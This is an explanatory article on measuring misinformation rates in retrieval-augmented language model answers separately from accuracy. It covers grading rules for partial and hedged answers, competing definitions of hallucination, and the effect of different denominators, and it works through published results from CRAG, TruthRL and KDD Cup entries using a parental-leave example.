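# Misinformation rates in retrieval-augmented language model answers, and why they are measured separately from accuracy

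## What counts as misinformation in an answer drawn from retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Organisations use it when the answer is in documents the model did not see in training, such as an internal staff handbook. The misinformation rate of a RAG system is the share of questions to which it gives a false answer, and its accuracy is the share it answers correctly. Evaluators measure the two separately because a system can also decline to answer, so they need not add up to 100 per cent.

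### From question to answer

Suppose an employee asks the company's AI assistant, "How many days of parental leave do I get?" The figure is 80 days in the current handbook, but 60 in an older edition still on the company's server.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the handbook and every other document into passages, perhaps a paragraph long, and stores each one with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the question arrives, the search step turns it into the same kind of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. The software then combines those passages and the question into a single text, the prompt, and the model uses it to write its answer. *The Survey of Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation in Large Language Models* (Huang and Huang, 2024) describes this as the basic workflow. Many systems add a step in which another model re-orders the passages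 and passes on only the best few.

The passages in the prompt are the retrieved context. The model also has parametric memory, meaning whatever it learned in training and can state without a document. The term goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020), which introduced RAG as a combination of parametric memory and a searchable index of Wikipedia. For the parental leave question, parametric memory might include the statutory minimum, other employers' policies, or a job advert in which the company described its benefits. The model can still draw on this information when the handbook is in the prompt, so its answer can come from the handbook, parametric memory, or both.

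Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a retrieval-augmented pipeline and, in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted its errors by the step that caused them. In one case, the software that divides documents into passages had cut off the sentence in which a company called Sunrise Holidays introduced an online booking platform, and the system replied that the documents did not specify the platform. In another, irrelevant passages that mentioned New York led the model to reply that a company called Retail Emporium was listed on the New York Stock Exchange, although the documents gave no basis for naming any exchange. In a third, the passages covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising, and the model stated that the company in question had raised no funds in December 2018. The first error left the user without an answer,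 while the other two gave the user a definite claim that the documents did not support.

### Correct, wrong or abstaining

Evaluators judge a reply against a reference answer, the answer they hold to be true, which here is 80 days. A reference answer holds for a particular time, and test designers handle this differently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer without documents. It includes only questions whose answers would not change and for which two people independently reached the same answer. But leave policies and many other things people look up do change. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a test built for RAG systems, includes questions about changing facts. It uses web search results saved when the questions were posed, so that the documents and reference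 answers would describe the same moment.

A reply can be correct, wrong or an abstention when compared with the reference answer. If the reference answer is 80 days, "You get 80 days of parental leave" is correct. "You get 60 days of parental leave" is wrong, whether the figure came from the old handbook or from no document at all. "I could not find your parental leave entitlement in the documents" is an abstention. Yang and colleagues also count "I don't know", a request to clarify the question, and even an empty reply after a system error as abstentions. A high share of abstentions may therefore reflect caution or a search service that keeps breaking down.

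Many real replies are harder to classify. Suppose the employee asks how many days of leave they get and at what pay, and the reference answer is "80 days at full pay".

The reply "You get 80 days" is true but incomplete. Wei and colleagues' rule counts it as "not attempted" because it does not fully give the reference answer but does not contradict any part of it. *Cortex* (2026), a study of moving text from a model's prompt into its parametric memory, uses SimpleQA with a reworded grading instruction that counts incomplete answers as "incorrect". The reply therefore raises the misinformation rate only under the *Cortex* instruction.

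Definitions also differ on hedged answers. Wei and colleagues would mark "I think it is 60 days at full pay, but check with HR" as incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer despite the hedge. *HalluScore* (2026) classifies a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an "error" rather than a "hallucination", since the model has not presented it as fact. An evaluation that reported only hallucinations under that definition would omit some false answers that reached users.

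A correct answer can also include a false detail, such as "80 days at full pay, which you must take before the child's first birthday" when the real limit is the second birthday. The reference answer does not include the deadline, so a grader who looks only for the reference answer and for contradictions of it can mark the reply correct. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, take the stricter view that a correct main answer does not make up for a false specific claim elsewhere in the reply. The *HalluScore* rules leave the main answer's label at "no hallucination" and record the false part separately. One reason to favor the stricter view is that the false deadline could do more harm than a missing figure to someone planning a year around a new child.

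Some evaluators add a fourth grade for replies that come close. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), another test without retrieved documents, gives the example of a heating value for coal coke. The reference answer is 24.8 to one decimal place, and "25" is graded partially correct while "28.0" is incorrect. Yang and colleagues grade useful answers with minor errors as "acceptable", but merge that grade with "perfect" when a language model does the grading, which hides the minor errors. Misinformation rates are comparable only if the evaluators graded these in-between replies by the same rule.

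### False answers without intent

In an answer from a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, "misinformation" describes the effect on the user. For example, an employee who gets a wrong figure for their leave might go back to work twenty days early. We can count that reply as misinformation without a theory of the model's inner workings, and most researchers call the same thing an "incorrect" or "hallucinated" answer. In ordinary speech, "misinformation" can suggest a lie or a campaign. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* defines it as false information that someone shares without meaning harm, and disinformation as false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm.

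Security specialists use the word in much the same way. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in the list of language-model risks kept by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), defines it as false or misleading information "that appears credible". One of its examples, which involved no attacker, is Air Canada's chatbot, which gave travellers wrong information and led to a successful lawsuit against the airline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the 2026 edition of the list extends the definition to incomplete and unsupported information that could influence a decision. A misinformation rate is narrower, because it does not count true answers that the documents don't support, even though they may be a risk worth managing.

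False material in the documents is different from misinformation in the answer. The old handbook's leave figure misinforms an employee only if it gets into an answer. The model may ignore that figure, and it may also give a wrong one when the right handbook is in the prompt. *RAG-Stress* (2026) isolates the influence of bad documents with a "misleading rate". This is the share, among questions a model answered correctly without documents, for which its reply matches a false answer inserted into the documents and does not match the reference answer. The rate excludes all other wrong answers, so it can be low while the misinformation rate is high. The similarly named "misinformation generation rate" in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) measures how often models write false articles when a user asks for them.

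### Supported by the documents, or true

The leave question also shows why a check against the documents cannot settle whether an answer is misinformation. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the two properties separately. A claim is faithful if the retrieved documents entail it, that is, if it follows from what is written there. It is factually true if established, verifiable knowledge supports it. Either can occur without the other, which gives four combinations:

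| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the retrieved context** | The search fetches the current handbook, and the model replies "80 days". | The search fetches only the old handbook, and the model replies "60 days". |
| **Not supported by the retrieved context** | The search fetches only passages on sick leave. The model reproduces a figure from a job advert in its training data: "80 days". | The search fetches only passages on sick leave. The model supplies a figure common among other employers: "120 days". |

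Every answer in the right-hand column counts as misinformation. This includes the reply "60 days", even though the model copied the passage accurately, as its designers intended.

Fadeeva and colleagues also express the table as a formula. The probability that a claim is true equals the probability that it is supported times the probability that a supported claim is true, plus the same product for unsupported claims. In an invented example, 80 per cent of a system's claims are supported and 95 per cent of those are true, while half of the unsupported claims are true. Overall, 86 per cent of the claims are then true and 14 per cent are false. A check for support alone would miss the false claims that the documents support, which are 4 per cent of all claims, and would flag the true claims that the documents don't support, which are another 10 per cent.

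What counts as true also depends on the question. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Copying that name is faithful to the passage but wrong if the question is who holds the office today, and it is right if the question is who held it according to the document. Likewise, an employee who asks what the old handbook allowed should get the answer "60 days", and the evaluators' reference answer has to change to match that question.

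### The meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the research reports hallucination rates, but researchers define hallucination differently. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries, notes that some use the word for text that conflicts with knowledge of the world (the right-hand column of the table), while others use it for text that departs from the source (the bottom row). Under the second definition, if a passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is a hallucination, although it is true. This definition has a long history, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination. Fadeeva and colleagues argue for the first definition in RAG because they consider catching false claims more important than catching unsupported ones.

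That argument is persuasive for a user who wants to know how much leave to book. The case for the source-based definition is largely practical. An evaluator can compare a reply with five passages, whereas checking whether it is true requires an outside authority, which can be difficult to define and even controversial, as *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper favors a third definition, under which a hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. If a model learned "60 days" from an old web page and no document in its input contradicts that figure, repeating it is not a hallucination under this definition, even though the figure is wrong for the employee.

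Graders can also treat the short reference answer as if it were a source. Valjakka and colleagues describe graders who label as hallucinated anything that the reference answer does not support. Suppose a reply says "80 days, and adoptive parents get the same", and both parts are true. The reference answer is only "80 days", so it does not support the remark about adoption, and a strict grader marks the whole reply as a hallucination. The grader wrongly treats "unsupported" as if it meant "contradicted", which is a much stronger condition.

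*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces such disagreements to choices that evaluators often leave unstated: what they take as the truth, what information the model could see, and which source prevails in a conflict. In its example, a model is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. To measure a misinformation rate in the parental leave case, evaluators must compare the answer with the leave the company actually grants rather than with the text the search retrieved.

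## How is the misinformation rate calculated?

After evaluators mark every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention, the misinformation rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. Researchers also divide wrong answers by other totals, and several call the result a "hallucination rate". Depending on which total they use, the same system can have a rate of 5 per cent or 31 per cent.

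### One test, seven figures

Suppose the company with the parental leave handbook tests its assistant on 1,000 questions. The documents answer 800 of them, and the assistant gets 680 of these right, gets 40 wrong, and abstains on 80. The other 200 are knowledge-gap questions, which the evaluators know the documents don't answer. The assistant gives wrong answers to 60 of these and abstains on 140. In total, it gives 680 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and abstains 220 times.

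The formulas below use the notation of Jackson and colleagues, whose AA-Omniscience benchmark has its own "hallucination rate". The letters *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct answers, partially correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, and *N* is their total. For now, *p* is zero.

| Figure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* / *N* | 680 / 1,000 = 68% |
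| Misinformation rate | *i* / *N* | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Coverage | (*c* + *p* + *i*) / *N* | 780 / 1,000 = 78% |
| Error rate when answering | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i*) | 100 / 780 = 12.8% |
| AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | 100 / 320 = 31.3% |
| Misinformation rate on knowledge-gap questions | *i* / *N*, for those questions only | 60 / 200 = 30% |
| Misinformation rate on answerable questions | *i* / *N*, for those questions only | 40 / 800 = 5% |

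If every attempted answer is either fully right or wrong, the misinformation rate equals coverage minus accuracy (78 − 68 = 10). *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses this identity in a proof about models that get more computing time before they answer. If the information available to a model limits its accuracy, a model that answers a larger share of questions than that limit must get some wrong. For example, if an assistant's accuracy stayed at 68 per cent while its coverage rose from 78 to 90 per cent, its misinformation rate would rise from 10 to 22 per cent.

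### Who needs which figure

The HR department that runs the assistant needs the misinformation rate to estimate how many false answers staff will receive. If staff ask 5,000 similar questions a month, the department can expect about 500 false answers.

An employee who has just received an answer needs the error rate when answering, because the questions the assistant abstained on no longer matter to them. About one answer in eight is wrong. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) instead reports the share of attempted answers that are right, which it calls "selective accuracy" (here 87.2 per cent). *KGHaluBench* (2026) also leaves abstentions out of the denominator, but calls one of its results a hallucination rate.

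The AA-Omniscience formula suits a developer who wants to know what a system does when it cannot give the right answer. Of the 320 questions the assistant did not get right, it answered 100 wrongly and declined to answer the rest. The current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the same formula. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants that remember earlier conversations, has a close equivalent. It counts refusals as incorrect and reports the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals.

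This figure can rise when the assistant improves, because its denominator leaves out correct answers. If the company improved its search step and the assistant then correctly answered the 80 answerable questions on which it had abstained, the AA-Omniscience rate would rise from 31.3 to 41.7 per cent, even though the assistant would still give 100 wrong answers. A system that answered 990 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and never abstained, would have an AA-Omniscience rate of 100 per cent and a misinformation rate of 1 per cent. The formula is therefore a reasonable measure of a tendency to guess, but a poor guide to how many false answers users will see.

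The last two rows of the table are useful to whoever maintains the documents. The misinformation rate is 30 per cent when staff ask about something no document covers. The 5 per cent figure is a rough forecast of the rate if every gap were filled, provided the assistant handles the new documents as well as the old ones.

The overall rate of 10 per cent is an average of those two rates, weighted by the share of each kind of question (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10). The same assistant would have a misinformation rate of 17.5 per cent if half the questions were knowledge-gap questions, and 6.25 per cent if one in twenty were. Two rates calculated with the same formula may therefore differ only because the evaluators chose different questions.

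### Comparing published rates

Changing the denominator can also change which system looks better. *KERAG* (2025) presents a retrieval system of that name and compares it with others on CRAG, the RAG test by Yang and colleagues. An earlier system called db3 had a lower misinformation rate than KERAG, answering 17.3 per cent of all questions wrongly against KERAG's 20.2 per cent. But db3 attempted 68.3 per cent of the questions, while KERAG attempted 93.4 per cent. Among attempted answers, KERAG had the lower error rate, at 21.6 per cent against 25.3 per cent. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, db3 again has the lower rate, at 35 per cent against 75 per cent.

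These conversions require at least two of the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and *KERAG* gives all three. Multiplying an AA-Omniscience rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the misinformation rate (in the company's example, 31.3 per cent of 32 per cent is 10 per cent). When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a "hallucination rate" of 81 per cent and an accuracy of 39 per cent, so it answered about 49 per cent of all questions wrongly. Converting an error rate when answering means multiplying it by the coverage instead.

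Without that extra figure, published rates of 13 and 31 per cent could describe the same system on the same test. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that most papers on hallucination measure a single, undifferentiated error rate, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that differing definitions make it extremely difficult to compare studies fairly.

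### Partly correct answers

Suppose a second look at the 680 right answers shows that 50 of them are incomplete, like "80 days" when the reference answer is "80 days at full pay". The evaluators then have at least four options:

| Treatment of the 50 incomplete answers | Misinformation rate | Error rate when answering | AA-Omniscience formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 12.8% | 31.3% |
| A separate grade, "partially correct" | 10% | 12.8% | 27.0% |
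| Not attempted | 10% | 13.7% | 27.0% |
| Wrong | 15% | 19.2% | 40.5% |

Jackson and colleagues give incomplete answers a separate grade, Wei and colleagues grade them "not attempted" in SimpleQA, and *Cortex* counts them as wrong. Yang and colleagues give a useful answer with minor errors half a point in their overall score, but this does not determine whether the answer counts as misinformation.

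The separate grade preserves the most information, since a reader who prefers another treatment can reclassify the 50 answers and recalculate the rate. If the evaluators must choose between right and wrong, an incomplete answer that contains nothing false should not raise the misinformation rate. An answer with a small false detail is harder to classify. Counting it as wrong gives a defensible upper figure, and leaving it out gives a lower one.

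### Answers with many claims

Evaluators usually grade an answer by splitting it into separate claims. A reply about parental leave, for example, might state the number of days, the pay, the notice period and who qualifies. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. A language model first rewrites the answer as simple statements, so that "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" becomes one statement about the country, one about the city and one about the year. A language model then labels each statement by comparing it with the reference answer, and a program counts the labels.

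The resulting score does not necessarily count false claims. Ispas and colleagues score correctness by recall, the share of the reference answer's statements that the reply contains. If the reference is "80 days" and the reply is "80 days, which you must take before the first birthday", recall is 100 per cent even if the deadline is false. They also describe a stricter score, F1, which falls to 67 per cent in this case. But F1 would fall equally if the deadline were true, because it penalises any statement missing from the reference. To find misinformation, evaluators must also check the additional claims.

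Evaluators can then report the share of claims that are false, or the share of answers with at least one false claim. The second figure is usually much higher. Suppose 2 per cent of claims are false and each answer contains ten claims. If errors are independent, meaning that one false claim doesn't change the chance of another, the chance that all ten claims are true is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. The other 18 per cent of answers contain at least one false claim. For a per-claim error rate *e* and *n* claims per answer, the share of answers with at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

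Errors within an answer are usually not independent. If the search step fetches the old handbook, the answer may get the days, the pay and the notice period wrong together, while an answer based on the current edition gets all three right. If 2 per cent of claims are false, a hundred answers with ten claims each contain 20 false claims. These affect 20 per cent of answers if each is in a different answer, but only 2 per cent if they are all in the same two.

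Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, measured misinformation in long documents both per claim and per document. They had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos from companies' official filings and other disclosures, then checked 77,272 claims against the same material. Depending on the agent, the material contradicted only 1.17 to 1.77 per cent of claims, but 37 to 41 per cent of memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

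Clustering made a large difference for one of the agents, OpenAI's Codex. Its memos averaged 63 claims, of which 1.77 per cent were contradicted, so the independence formula predicts that about 68 per cent of the memos contain an error. The actual figure was 37 per cent. When a Codex memo had any contradicted claims, it had three on average, and 25 of its 360 memos had six or more. A third of Codex's contradicted claims were false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. In one memo on the retailer Home Depot, Codex repeated such a statement about comparable sales growth in three sections. The DeepSeek agent's errors were more spread out, and the formula predicts 43 per cent for its memos, close to the actual 40 per cent. Because Codex's errors were clustered, it had the lowest error rate per memo despite having the highest per claim.

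*AgenticFinBench* (2026) tested 18 financial agent set-ups on 230 real requests and found a similar contrast between the two measures. Depending on the set-up, 0.03 to 2.38 per cent of claims were hallucinated, and 0.9 to 47 per cent of responses contained at least one hallucinated claim. These figures exclude false claims that an agent copied from a retrieved source, so they may understate the misinformation that users received.

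The per-answer rate matters more to a person who will act on the whole answer, because they cannot tell which claim is false and a single false claim may mislead them. Padding also lowers the per-claim rate. If one of an answer's five claims is false, its error rate is 20 per cent, and adding fifteen true but unnecessary claims lowers it to 5 per cent. The per-answer rate has the opposite weakness, because a longer answer has more chances to include an error even if its author is equally careful.

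Per-answer rates also depend on the rule for deciding that an answer contains misinformation. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of answers with any claim that the documents do not support, even if the claim is true. A more lenient method is to rate the answer as a whole. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that most longer responses with the highest possible overall accuracy rating still had at least one section that reviewers had marked as containing an error.

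OpenAI has used several of these rules for the same model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, measures errors in ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, both by claim and by whole response. In the underlying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gpt-5-thinking's error rate is 4.5 per cent of claims and 4.8 per cent of responses. The rates are close because the first includes minor errors, while the second counts only responses with a major error. The system card also reports a "hallucination rate" of 40 per cent for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA without web access, meaning that it answered 40 per cent of all questions wrongly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead counts responses with any error, and tests the model on harder cases, taken from conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. Its rate is therefore not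 directly comparable with the 4.8 per cent, which counts only major errors in ordinary conversations.

### Weighting errors by severity

The split between major and minor errors is a simple form of severity weighting. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper by US Food and Drug Administration staff, supports a distinction of this kind. It defines a hallucination as a plausible error that can be either impactful or benign for the task at hand. For example, a wrong room number for the HR office is a nuisance, but an employee who believes they have 120 days of leave instead of 80 could be absent without permission for 40 days.

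An unweighted count of claims can change very little when the most important claim is wrong. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) compared normal responses with responses in which the key information was wrong. FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of claims that are supported, was only about 5 to 7 per cent lower for the wrong responses, because most of their other claims were still supported. Checking whether any vital claim was wrong caught 75 per cent of the wrong responses to open-ended questions and almost 90 per cent of those to questions with a single answer.

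The most common errors are not necessarily the most dangerous. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that 42.4 per cent of expert-confirmed hallucinations were wrong numeric thresholds. Fabricated attributions, which it describes as the most clinically dangerous type, were the rarest at 10.2 per cent.

Evaluators calculate a severity-weighted rate by giving each wrong answer points for its potential harm, then dividing the total by the number of questions asked. *AgenticFinBench* deducts 3 points for a minor factual error, 12 for a major one that weakens a substantive part of the response, and 25 for a critical one, such as an error that reverses the main conclusion. Suppose the company uses these weights and finds that, of its assistant's 100 wrong answers, 70 are minor, 25 major and 5 critical. They add up to 635 points, or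 0.64 per question. A rival assistant gives 60 wrong answers to the same 1,000 questions, but 10 are minor, 20 major and 30 critical. Its misinformation rate is lower, at 6 per cent, but its weighted rate is higher, at 1.02 points per question.

*AgenticFinBench* also counts errors with the same root only once, so an agent that repeats one false figure in three sections loses points for a single mistake. Some evidence suggests that this grading matches expert judgement better than a flat penalty does. The researchers asked financial experts to pick the better answer in pairs whose order changed when factual errors affected the score. The graded score agreed with the experts on 66.1 per cent of the pairs, against 54.7 per cent for a score that deducted 8 points for every hallucinated claim. The comparison does not separate the effect of the severity levels from that of counting repeated errors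 once.

The weights are a judgement about harm, and a hospital and an HR department could reasonably choose different ones. If the evaluators publish the number of errors at each level alongside the weighted rate, readers can apply their own weights.

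## Why can accuracy not stand in for the misinformation rate?

Once evaluators have settled how to treat partly correct answers, every reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. The three shares therefore add up to one:

accuracy + misinformation rate + abstention rate = 1

If a system never abstains, its misinformation rate is 100 per cent minus its accuracy. Otherwise, accuracy sets only an upper limit on that rate. The assistant in the parental leave example answers 68 per cent of questions correctly, so it could answer between 0 and 32 per cent wrongly. It abstains on 22 per cent, so its misinformation rate is 10 per cent. An assistant with the same accuracy that never abstained would give staff more than three times as many false answers.

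The maximum possible misinformation rate falls as accuracy rises. At 97 per cent accuracy, no more than 3 per cent of answers can be wrong, but one system could still give 30 false answers per thousand questions while another gives two, which is a large difference.

Models with the same accuracy can give wrong answers at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench*, a test without retrieved documents, the small models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each answered 38.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Llama answered 30 per cent wrongly and abstained on about 31 per cent, while Gemma answered 58.7 per cent wrongly and abstained on less than 3 per cent.

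### The CRAG benchmark

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, showed how this applies to RAG in 2024 with CRAG, a benchmark of 4,409 questions about finance, sports, music, film and an open category. The questions are of eight types. Some ask for a simple fact, or for a fact under a condition, such as a share price on a given date. Others require a comparison, a count, a full set of items, a calculation or a chain of several facts. The last type rests on a false premise, such as a question about the rap album Taylor Swift made before turning to pop, when she made no such album.

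Each question comes with up to 50 saved web pages, and systems can also query mock databases that cover 2.6 million people, companies, films and other entities. Yang and colleagues estimate that the full set of pages contains the necessary facts for 85 per cent of questions, and that the top five pages contain them for about 69 per cent. Because the facts are sometimes missing, researchers can see whether a system declines to answer when it lacks them.

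The four grades are "perfect" (1 point), "acceptable" (0.5), "missing", which means an abstention (0), and "incorrect" (−1). In the results below, accuracy counts both perfect and acceptable answers. The researchers put 1,335 of the questions to GPT-4 Turbo and told it in the prompt to reply "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Accuracy | Misinformation rate | Abstention rate | Error rate when answering |
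|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 33.5% | 13.5% | 53.0% | 28.7% |
| Text from five web pages | 35.9% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 44.0% |
| Text from five web pages, plus databases | 41.3% | 25.1% | 33.6% | 37.8% |
| Text from up to 50 web pages, plus databases | 43.6% | 30.1% | 26.3% | 40.8% |

When the model had text from five web pages, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points, but the misinformation rate more than doubled. On 1,335 questions, that is about 32 more right answers and 196 more wrong ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the web pages helped a little.

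The researchers also tested seven other models, and all of them gave more right answers and more wrong answers when they had the web pages. The misinformation rate rose only from 28.9 to 31.1 per cent for Llama 3 70B, but from 28.7 to 61 per cent for the older Llama 2 70B. Mixtral with web pages was about as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo without them (33.6 and 33.5 per cent), but gave more than three times as many wrong answers (44.4 and 13.5 per cent).

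Yang and colleagues attribute the additional wrong answers to irrelevant passages that distracted the models. The database results fit this explanation. Database entries are short and precise, and when GPT-4 Turbo had them as well as the five web pages, its accuracy rose and its misinformation rate fell.

Irrelevant passages may not be the whole explanation, though, because having any documents seems to make models less cautious. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieved text and on 52 per cent with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. They suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence. Even when the passages contained enough information to answer, the models usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Better search would therefore remove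 only some of the errors.

CRAG's researchers also tested five commercial products between May and July 2024. These used their own search tools, and people graded the answers. Every question counts equally in these figures:

| Product | Perfect | Acceptable | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 62.6% | 11.7% | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Gemini Advanced | 60.8% | 10.1% | 16.6% | 12.5% |
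| ChatGPT Plus | 59.8% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Meta's smart-glasses assistant | 52.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Perplexity.ai | 55.8% | 8.8% | 25.3% | 10.1% |

If acceptable answers count as correct, Copilot Pro and ChatGPT Plus were almost equally accurate, at 74.3 and 73.1 per cent. But ChatGPT Plus gave seven more wrong answers per hundred questions. Meta's assistant had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest misinformation rate.

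All of these models and products have long been superseded, and their rates don't indicate how a current system would score. A more accurate system can still have a higher misinformation rate, though. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three newer commercial products and found that the most accurate one also gave the largest share of wrong answers.

### Later results on CRAG

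CRAG was the basis for a challenge in the 2024 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition. Entrants lost a point for each wrong answer, so they had a reason to make their systems abstain. Xia, Chen and Gao (2024) describe in *Winning Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 24* how their team, db3, won all three tasks, with scores of 28.4, 42.7 and 47.8 per cent.

They first tried a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. This reduced wrong answers, but the model also began to abstain on questions it could have answered correctly. They therefore had the model answer the training questions, checked its answers, and used the results to train it when to abstain. If the model was right, the training target was the reference answer. If it was wrong and the retrieved text did not contain the answer, the target was "I don't know". If it was wrong although the text did contain the answer,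 the target was still the reference answer, in the hope that the model would learn to use the text more carefully.

Later systems answered many more questions correctly without a matching rise in errors. *KERAG* compares its system with db3. Its accuracy was 22 points higher, but its misinformation rate was only 3 points higher because it mostly replaced abstentions with right answers. Another 2024 entry, apex, came between them on both measures.

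The clearest evidence comes from researchers who changed only how they trained a model. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two small open models in several ways and tested them on CRAG with retrieved documents:

| Base model | Training | Accuracy | Misinformation rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None (prompt only) | 49.0% | 38.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Imitation of reference answers | 48.8% | 51.2% | 0% |
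| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 50.4% | 17.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward for accuracy only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three Qwen versions are within two points of each other in accuracy, yet one gives three times as many wrong answers as another.

The two trained Llama versions differ in their reward. In both cases, the model produced several replies to each question, and training reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. The accuracy-only reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so training did not favour abstentions over wrong answers. With this reward, abstentions almost disappeared. TruthRL's reward gives an abstention 0 instead, so when the other replies are wrong, an abstention scores above average and the model learns to abstain more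 often. If the group also includes a correct answer, that answer scores highest, which discourages needless abstentions.

A buyer who compared the two Llama versions by accuracy would choose the one trained for accuracy. Per hundred questions, that version gives about 4 more right answers than the other, but also 20 more wrong ones. On the hardest questions, which almost no version answered correctly, the accuracy-trained model was wrong nearly every time, while the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5 per cent. Both base models are far weaker than today's leading systems, but the incentive to guess comes from the reward, not the model's size.

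### CRAG's successor

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CRAG-MM*, extended the benchmark to questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A user might look at a sofa, for example, and ask what it costs online. The test has about 6,500 single questions and 2,000 longer conversations, and it was the basis for a KDD Cup challenge in 2025. These are some of the results for single questions:

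| System | Accuracy | Misinformation rate | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B with basic retrieval | 35.3% | 43.9% | 20.8% |
| KDD Cup winning team | 29.3% | 9.6% | 61.2% |
| Gemini-based product | 58.2% | 38.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5-based product | 62.7% | 30.5% | 6.8% |

The winning team was less accurate than the basic system and would have lost to it in a contest scored by accuracy. The comparison is approximate because the winners' results come from a different portion of the questions. Training the model to abstain was again a main part of the method in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which won the grand prize for questions about first-person images.

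Accuracy and the misinformation rate are both still needed when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, as they were in the competition. The winning team and the Gemini-based product had almost the same net score, 19.7 and 19.5 points, but the product gave twice as many right answers and four times as many wrong ones.

A low misinformation rate is no substitute for accuracy either. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) describes another entry, one version of which answered fewer than 1 per cent of questions wrongly. That version answered only about 4 per cent correctly and abstained on 95 per cent, and few users would want an assistant that abstains so often. A less cautious version answered 14.4 per cent correctly and 2.9 per cent wrongly. The percentages suggest that the test had only about a hundred questions, so the exact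 rates are uncertain.

### Do the two measures move together in practice?

It is reasonable to expect a more capable system to give more right answers and fewer wrong ones. If that always happened, accuracy would at least rank systems correctly, even if it could not give the misinformation rate itself. Whether it happens depends on how a system handles the questions it can't answer correctly:

misinformation rate = *g* × (1 − accuracy)

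Here *g* is the AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate", the share of those questions that the system answers wrongly instead of abstaining. If *g* stays the same, any gain in accuracy lowers the misinformation rate.

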